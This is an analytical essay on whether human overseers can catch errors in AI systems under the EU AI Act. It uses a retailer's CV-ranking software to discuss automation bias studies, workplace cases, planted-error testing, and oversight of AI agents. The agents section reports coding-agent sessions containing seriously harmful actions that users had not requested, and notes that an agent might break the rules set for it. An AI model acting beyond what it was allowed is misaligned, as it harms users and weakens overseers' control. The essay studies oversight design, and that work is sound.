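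### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A more accurate system might make people less careful. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a software job. He built the applications from an international skills survey whose participants had taken a maths test. The recruiters had to judge only maths ability, so he could check every decision against a test score. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate theirs was.

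| Assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% |

Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds more, while those with the better AI spent no extra time. Dell'Acqua concludes that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when a system is good, and that a company may get better results from a less accurate one.

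The economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. If the recruiters with the better AI had simply accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time, but their interventions reduced accuracy to 74%. He also doubts that the difference between the better and the weaker AI would appear if the experiment were repeated. Measured by right and wrong decisions alone, the gap is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The difference is borderline significant only on a measure that includes how confident the recruiters were.

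Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters followed the better AI about 74% of the time. Given their accuracy, this implies they caught roughly half of its errors but overrode more than a fifth of its correct recommendations. Because the AI was usually right, they added far more errors than they removed. This estimate is rough, since the same calculation for the weaker AI gives a catch rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe. But recruiters with the perfect AI also overrode correct recommendations. They reversed about 15% of them, even though they knew the AI was right more than 99% of the time.

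Collins's interpretation better fits the accuracy figures, and Dell'Acqua's better fits the time people spent. The two are compatible, because a recruiter can read quickly and still override often, without having a good reason each time.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure detection more directly, because researchers can insert errors into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

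NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that doctors given sound AI suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Using the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants used them.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice harming. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

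An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more than very experienced ones. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

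These percentages can be put into the formula roughly. Inexperienced readers caught 20% of the wrong suggestions and overrode about 20% of the correct ones, so their overrides hardly depended on whether the suggestion was right. With 30% of suggestions wrong, they would have raised the error rate to about 38%, while very experienced readers would have reduced it to about 29%. That is a small gain for experts who saw the same images as the supposed AI, but it may still matter in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second test.

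### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It expressed each result in standard deviations to compare different tasks. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. The losses arose in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in content-creation tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that relative ability also mattered. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54.

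Those experiments mostly predate today's AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger meta-analysis that updates itself automatically, makes it harder to dismiss the loss as a feature of old systems. It puts the advantage of people working with AI over people alone at 0.53, and their loss against the better of the person or the AI alone at 0.35. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have changed. Results also differ widely between studies.

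Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* include a measurement of the AI working alone. The other 91% can be evidence that AI helps people, but not that people improve the AI's results. So a vendor that cites research on how much better recruiters perform with software has not shown that its software is safer with a recruiter involved.

In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a more recent meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the evidence on such collaboration as preliminary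 and highly uncertain.

The AI Act does not require a person and a system together to outperform the better of the two alone, which is a demanding standard. If the retailer would have recruiters make the decisions anyway, the fair comparison is with recruiters alone, and AI usually helps. But if human oversight is the reason for letting the system influence who gets a job, the comparison is with the system alone, and the evidence supports oversight mainly where people are better at the task than the system. Average accuracy can also hide rare but severe mistakes, so an overseer who slightly lowers it might still be worth having if she reliably stops the worst ones.

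### Loss of skill

Overseers may also become worse at the task as they get used to the system. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. These data, published in 2025, come from ordinary practice rather than a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

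The evidence on language models is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports concerns that trainees who rely on a model for answers will not learn to reason through a diagnosis themselves, but these concerns come largely from opinion papers and surveys. Dell'Acqua's experiment took about an hour per recruiter, too short to show whether recruiters lose skill over years.

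If they do, oversight would deteriorate without any change to the software. Suspending a system that may be faulty would also become riskier, because recruiters who have spent years reviewing ranked lists may judge applications badly on their own, and new recruiters may never have learned to judge them unaided. The retailer could maintain these skills by having recruiters fill some vacancies without the ranking. Comparing the results with those for vacancies filled using the ranking would also help it judge whether the system improves on its recruiters.

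### When people do correct a system

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of these participants. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a computer-generated risk score to help decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores.

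Evidence from a hospital trial is more ambiguous. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by specialists who had a chatbot's help with notes by specialists who did not, and found no systematic difference. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. The comparison also does not show whether the specialists would have noticed a serious error.

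Overseers seem more likely to succeed when they are experienced, have their own information and can spot an error from a single case. The Allegheny workers were experienced, heard the caller and could look up the family's records. They could see that a score was wrong when it contradicted a detailed account of an injury. By contrast, the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had four minutes, five short CVs and no way to see a pattern.

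Feedback also matters. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research underestimates what people and AI can achieve together because it neglects human learning, for example from seeing the correct answer after each case. That criticism of the experiments is fair, but recruiters rarely get such feedback on the applicants they reject. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also complained about the lack of feedback. The Commission's summary of that experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

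Whether a recruiter notices the CV-ranking system's errors depends on the kind of error. A recruiter who opens an application can notice that the software misread a scanned page or failed to recognise a foreign degree, but is unlikely to detect a small bias against women by checking individual lists, however closely.

### Explanations and warnings

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing overseers why a system reached its result does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, discriminatory advice still affected participants' choices even though the screen showed them that gender counted towards the grade.

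An explanation helps most when the overseer can check it. If an applicant's low ranking is explained by her lack of a driving licence, and her CV lists one, the recruiter can correct the error in seconds. If the explanation is that her "career profile" is a weak match, the recruiter has nothing to check, and the explanation may only make the score seem better founded.

General warnings seem to have little effect. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre warned participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair AI. The doctors in Pakistan had already spent 20 hours learning about AI. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. This appeared to increase selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%, but none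 of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone probably achieves little.

Warnings about a specific case are more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings and traffic lights from the assessments of three other language models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

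The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points, and the trial does not separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure. Besides making doctors attentive, the traffic light gave them a further opinion on the case, which will help only if the other models do not make the same mistake. A vendor could similarly flag applications on which several differently built models disagree.

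### Judging first and planting errors

The overseer can also record her own judgement before she sees the output, so that the system cannot influence it. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who did this were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. In the formula, that raises both the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overrides. The method therefore suits systems that err often or whose errors are very serious. It also requires the recruiter to read each CV in full, so the retailer loses most of the time it hoped to save. Using the method on a random sample would take less time.

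People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a laboratory task, volunteers searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In most of the experiments above, the advice was wrong in 15% to 50% of cases. Overseers of a system that errs less often may well catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants did.

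Airports deal with this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-ray scans of real bags, then telling the screener whether she spotted them. A retailer could insert invented applicants with deliberately wrong rankings. This would give recruiters the feedback that hiring normally lacks, and show the retailer what share of the planted errors they catch. The retailer should also plant correct rankings of invented applicants, or recruiters will learn that overriding is always rewarded. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, since practice at spotting absurd rankings may not help with subtle ones. None of the hiring experiments above tested whether planting errors improves detection. Using planted errors as a regulatory test raises separate questions.

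### A second reviewer

Suppose two recruiters each catch 60% of the system's errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, so together they catch 84%. But their mistaken overrides accumulate too. The outcome depends on whether one reviewer can override the system alone or both must agree. If the system errs 10% of the time and each recruiter wrongly overrides 5% of correct recommendations, the results are:

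| Who can override | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Either of two reviewers | 84% | 9.75% | 10.4% |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 36% | 0.25% | 6.6% |

Letting either reviewer override catches the most errors but leaves the retailer slightly worse off than having no reviewers. This arrangement becomes the best of the three if a missed error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful override. The AI Act's two-person rule for face recognition works this way, because either person can block a match by refusing to confirm it. The rule makes sense where acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one.

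The figure of 84% is right only if a recruiter is as likely to catch an error her colleague missed as any other error. In practice, some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each recruiter catches all of the obvious errors, which are half the total, but only 20% of the subtle ones. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 68%.

Shared assumptions also make overseers less likely to notice a system's errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. A retailer's hiring system, for example, may have learned to mark down career breaks because it was trained on past decisions by the same recruiters who now review its rankings. Those recruiters would probably overlook the problem, as would a colleague from the same department.

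The retailer can make the reviews more independent by hiding the system's ranking and the first recruiter's decision from the second recruiter. It can also choose a second reviewer with different information, such as an analyst who compares results for women and men across all vacancies. Sending the same annotated list to another recruiter is easier, but it encourages each recruiter to rely on the other. If that lowers their individual catch rates from 60% to 40%, the pair will catch only 64% of errors even if their misses are independent, little more than the 60% that one careful recruiter would catch alone.

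## Whether overseers have the authority, time and reason to intervene

A recruiter who notices that the CV-ranking system has wrongly rejected someone still has to put that applicant back on the list. She may be too busy, her manager may forbid it, or she may fear being blamed if the applicant does badly in the job. Laboratory experiments rarely capture these pressures, so the best evidence comes from workplaces.

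### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each eligible for different kinds of help. It calculated a score from 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and interview answers. The third group, about 30% of the total, got little help in practice. A clerk could accept or change each result. Unemployed people had no right to demand human intervention, so they relied largely on the clerk to change a wrong result.

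Clerks changed just under one in 100 results, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

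Disagreeing with the software also took more work than accepting its result, which required no explanation. The software recorded every change and required the clerk to type a justification, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

The low override rate did not mean that clerks trusted the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), based on interviews, documents and statistics, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. Some worked around it without openly correcting it. They could do this during the interview, when the clerk had to match each person's main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options, because a different choice could change the score.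 Override statistics do not include these workarounds.

### Time, targets and authority elsewhere

Australian officials were formally responsible for checking the debt notices that the Robodebt scheme generated, and they had the power to stop wrong ones. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

Review times can be very short. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Social media moderators often have only seconds to judge an item that software has flagged.

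Other overseers have time but no authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Private employers can create similar pressure without an explicit rule. The EDPS notes that HR and banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A recruiter may let an unfair rejection stand because she believes her employer would want her to.

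### What an override rate can show

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show how good their oversight was.

Suppose officers review 2,000 assessments, of which 100 are wrong, and they change 100, an override rate of 5%. If they change exactly the wrong ones, no errors remain. If they pick 100 at random, the override rate is the same, but they correct about five errors and spoil about 95 correct assessments, which leaves about 190 errors.

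The override rate is more informative alongside the system's error rate, because each override can correct at most one error. If the Polish software had put 10% of people in the wrong group, clerks who changed 1% of results would have openly corrected at most a tenth of its errors.

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently override software recommendations to release defendants before trial. These overrides increase detention, and judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

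Fear of blame could explain both the Polish and the American patterns, although neither set of studies proves this. A judge who releases a defendant risks public criticism if that person commits a crime, but she hears little about people she detained unnecessarily. She therefore has a reason to override a recommendation to release. A Polish clerk risked more blame by departing from the software's result than by following it, so she had a reason to accept it.

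The recruiter is in much the same position as the clerk. If she interviews a low-ranked applicant who is then hired and performs badly, her manager can ask why she ignored the system. If she leaves out a good applicant, her manager will probably never find out.

### Green's argument that oversight legitimises flawed systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, draft laws, official guidance and manuals. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others require human discretion or "meaningful" oversight, but none defines what makes oversight meaningful.

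He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore do harm. They reassure officials and the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and they shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to frontline staff with little power over it.

Green's main example is a 2016 judgment, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing people, provided they also used their own discretion. The court praised such tools for their reliable predictions but ordered that a list of concerns accompany COMPAS. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool has to influence sentences to improve them, so one that may only confirm what a judge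 would have decided anyway serves no purpose.

He similarly argues that if officials trust a system so little that they want staff to override it regularly, they should improve the system or stop using it.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the AI Act, because oversight is only one of its seven requirements and does not excuse a breach of the others. Green's argument is stronger where human involvement relaxes the rules, as it can under the GDPR.

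The argument also depends on oversight failing. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were able to override many of their system's errors, so his evidence supports testing oversight before relying on it rather than abandoning it. He reaches much the same conclusion, proposing that a public agency be required to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain approval after public review before using it. It is hard to imagine this kind of public review for a retailer's hiring software, but the retailer could still test its oversight before using the software.

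### Elish's argument about blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator shields the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to regain control. She argues that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, so a design that relies on them to do so makes failure more likely. Investigators and the public may then blame "pilot error", a label that the EDPS warns can hide poor training, confusing controls or pressure from the employer.

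In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to ensure that she paid attention. She was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her a monotonous task that few people can do well for hours. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

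Recruiters rarely face emergencies, so Elish's point about sudden handovers matters less in hiring, but her point about blame still applies. If journalists discovered that the CV-ranking system marked down women, the retailer could reply that a recruiter had approved every list. Whether the recruiter or the retailer is legally responsible is a separate question.

Fear of blame can also make oversight worse. A recruiter who fears being made a scapegoat may hide mistakes or stick to the ranking because it is easier to defend. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the causes of a failure instead of looking for a culprit. When a controller misses an alert, for instance, organisations should ask why she had so many to deal with.

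### The reply that these are faults of job design

This evidence does not prove that people cannot oversee automated systems. The Polish clerks had too little time, and some of their managers banned overrides, so a defender of oversight can argue that the clerks would have done better in a properly designed job.

The Polish case offers some support. Job centres across the country used the same software, but in many areas staff let the computer decide, while in others they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska, in *How Context Matters*, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation. She finds that policy, organisational, professional and technological factors shape oversight in the Polish system. An employer or a legislator can change all of these to some degree.

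The Allegheny workers' experience also supports the reply. It suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval need not prevent overrides if staff have good grounds for them and supervisors take those grounds seriously.

This evidence comes from observing workplaces, not from experiments that randomly gave some offices lower caseloads or more authority. Polish offices that used the software more critically may also have had better staff. The evidence makes it likely that job design matters but does not show how much a given change would help.

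Some oversight tasks may also be impossible, however good the overseer's working conditions are. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. For example, an overseer looking at a single list could not detect a small bias between groups, even with more time and authority.

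Better jobs for overseers also require more staff time. Reading 200 applications for three minutes each takes ten hours. If the retailer allows one hour per vacancy, the recruiter can read only 20 of them, and the other 180 applicants get no human review. Allowing all ten hours would use up most of the time the retailer bought the software to save.

### AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own. The retailer might ask an agent to fill a vacancy, and it would then advertise the job, read applications, send follow-up questions, reject some applicants and schedule interviews. A recruiter who had to approve every step could face hundreds of requests.

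The best data on how people handle requests for approval come from programming. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands. Most commands are harmless, so this rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about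 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if users let it work without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The result was similar in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

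Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans probably conflicted with users' preferences rather than contained errors. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a few important decisions than with a long series of small ones, which supports the job-design reply.

The Decoder reports that experienced users let the agent run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The figures do not measure whether users interrupt at the right moments.

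In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. A programming agent is not usually a high-risk system under the AI Act, but an agent that screens job applicants would be. Because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, an automated check could support a recruiter's oversight of that agent but not replace it.

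### Whether Article 14 can work for agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. The overseer must be able to understand what the system is doing and stop it or reverse its output. But agents can act faster than people can follow, and several may interact with one another. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the situations that should trigger it, and overseers can't reverse an action unless there is a safe earlier state to return to. The retailer can cancel an interview invitation, for example, but a rejected applicant may already have accepted another job.

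Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that deployers do not have to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify, which seems too strong. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording implies that deployers will implement the measures. Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they note that close oversight of an agent is costly and undermines the reason for using one.

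Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts. They argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing overall patterns reveals some harms too late. Their alternative has three phases:

- Specification. The person in charge sets rules, limits and values for the agent, along with the conditions under which it must hand over to a human.
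- Action. The agent works on its own within these limits and stops or asks for help when one of the conditions applies.
- Inspection. The person reads the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, then revises the rules for the next round.

In the retailer's case, the rules might forbid the agent to count career breaks against applicants. They might also require the agent to hand the recruiter any application it could not read in full, and to hold all rejections until the recruiter had checked them. The recruiter would make fewer but more important decisions.

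The proposal is promising, but it is a philosophical account and includes no experimental test. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it can create an illusion of control, and they list four points at which it can fail. The retailer might choose the wrong rules (specification) or express them in a form the agent misapplies (translation). The agent might break the rules (compliance), or nobody might read the logs carefully (inspection). The objection to kill switches also applies, because someone has to think of the handover conditions in advance.

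Rules set in advance would not satisfy Article 14 on their own, since the overseer must also be able to intervene while the system is in use. Baum and colleagues accept this and present their approach as an addition to intervention. It works best if the agent needs approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a rejection.

### What an employer can change

A caseload limit should be based on how long a proper review takes. If that is three minutes, a recruiter with two hours can review 40 applications, and the retailer should not record that she has reviewed 200. The drop in refusals during the Claude Code experiment suggests also limiting how long she reviews without a break. These limits make careful work possible but do not guarantee it, because a recruiter can leave an application open for three minutes without reading it.

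Overseers' authority to override the system needs protection from managers. The retailer can prohibit store managers from banning overrides and promise that nobody will be penalised for an override made in good faith. The promise will achieve little if the recruiter's bonus depends on how quickly she fills vacancies, so the retailer may also have to change its targets.

Requiring written justifications for overrides helps the vendor find faults, but in Poland it made it easier to agree with the system. The retailer could ask for a brief reason for every override and for a random sample of acceptances. A recruiter would then know that she might have to explain either decision.

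Separate oversight staff do not depend on the hiring manager for promotion. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing the organisation on the assumption that overseers may be biased or self-interested. People would rotate through oversight roles, so that they do not grow too close to those they check, and several people would be involved in decisions. However, separate staff know less about each vacancy, and like Ofqual's advisory group they achieve nothing if managers can ignore them. They need the power to suspend the system, or at least to hold back rejections.

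Reviewing aggregate results is the only one of these measures that can reliably reveal a small bias against a group. It works better alongside a review of randomly sampled individual cases. Suppose the system rejects 2,000 applicants a year and the retailer has someone read 100 of their applications. At three minutes each, this takes five hours. If four of the 100 applicants should have reached the shortlist, the system has probably rejected around 80 qualified people, although a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error.

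The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no individual check. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny of high-risk cases and those where the system is uncertain. Timing matters most for job applicants, because if the retailer draws its sample before it sends any rejections, it can still reconsider everyone if it finds a problem in the sample.

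A small retailer may be unable to pay for separate staff or for ten hours of reading per vacancy. It could still use the software to sort applications while recruiters read all of them, or use it only for vacancies with few applicants. If it can do neither, it should not count on its recruiters to catch the software's errors.

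## How failed oversight can be proved and corrected

A recruiter who overlooks a wrongful rejection leaves much the same record as one who reads every application and finds nothing to correct, so outsiders need more than records to judge whether the retailer's oversight works.

### What records can prove

The retailer can easily document that it appointed an overseer, trained her and allowed her to override the CV-ranking system. The absence of these documents may be enough to prove a breach. An authority can act without an experiment if a retailer appointed nobody or its managers banned overrides in writing.

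Logs can expose other failures. If recruiters opened only 15% of applications, nobody reviewed the rest. If a recruiter confirmed 60 rejections within a minute, she cannot have read them. A log that looks normal proves much less, because it shows how long an application was open, not whether the recruiter would have noticed an error.

A CV-ranking system's log may record every score but not whether or when anyone opened the application. Article 12 of the AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match.

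In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check oversight. A checklist covers items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers observe whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one even if its oversight is ineffective. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available.

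### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Article 14(4)(b) requires the vendor to supply its system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, examines whether anyone could enforce this. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, the vendor must find out whether its measures work, and that adding a sentence about automation bias to the instructions is not enough. On their view, evidence that recruiters rely too much on the system can show that the vendor failed in its duty.

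A single decision rarely proves automation bias. A recruiter who accepts a wrong ranking may have trusted the software too much, or she may have read the CV carefully and made the same mistake herself. To tell the difference, an investigator would need many decisions, ideally including some made without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a company's oversight as an experiment would usually cost too much. There is also no standard test for automation bias. Psychologists have one for unconscious social biases, the Implicit Association Test, but they still dispute how well it predicts behaviour, and automation bias is a different kind of problem, mainly one of attention.

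Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. A psychologist could review what the vendor told overseers and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. Such testimony should work when conditions made careful review impossible. When conditions look reasonable, the expert has much less to examine, and planting known errors in the recruiters' ordinary work would provide better evidence. It should also cost less than re-enacting past decisions in a laboratory.

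Any test also needs cases with a right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider has declared that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and the women's rate is 75% of the men's. But the overseer must apply discrimination law, not the provider's threshold, and may reasonably consider the list fair. An authority can avoid this dispute by planting errors that nobody would defend, such as a missed qualification, but it then learns little about how recruiters handle disputed cases.

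### Dividing responsibility between provider and deployer

The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, yet the deployer controls many causes of that bias, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty under Article 26(2) to provide training and support should include measures against automation bias. This is a sensible reading, but no court has confirmed it.

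Even on this reading, the vendor and the retailer can blame each other if recruiters accept nearly every ranking. The vendor can point to the 20 seconds recruiters have for each application, and the retailer can point to the screen, which shows the score in large figures and hides the CV behind two clicks. To settle the dispute, an authority has to change one of these factors at a time and see whether recruiters catch more errors.

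The Act's focus on over-reliance also gives vendors an incentive to make recruiters too sceptical. A vendor could attach a warning to every ranking, and the resulting mistaken overrides would harm the retailer and its applicants. A fair test therefore has to count mistaken overrides as well as missed errors.

### The European standard on oversight

CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard that should make these duties more specific. In February 2026 a single draft still covered oversight, logging and transparency, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which appears in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

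The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, shows how it approaches the subject. Oversight is part of risk management, which includes identifying risk scenarios and considering how quickly a person would have to react. The draft distinguishes three kinds of measure: review after the event, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on:

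- overloaded overseers;
- cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time;
- limits on the risk that remains when the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer;
- testing for automation bias.

The clause on testing could matter most, because Article 14 mentions only awareness of over-reliance. Its value will depend on the kind of test the final standard requires. Measuring how often recruiters accept wrong rankings would give an authority something to check, while asking them whether they feel they rely too much on the software would add little.

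BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the draft will probably do more to regulate the vendor's product than the retailer's staffing.

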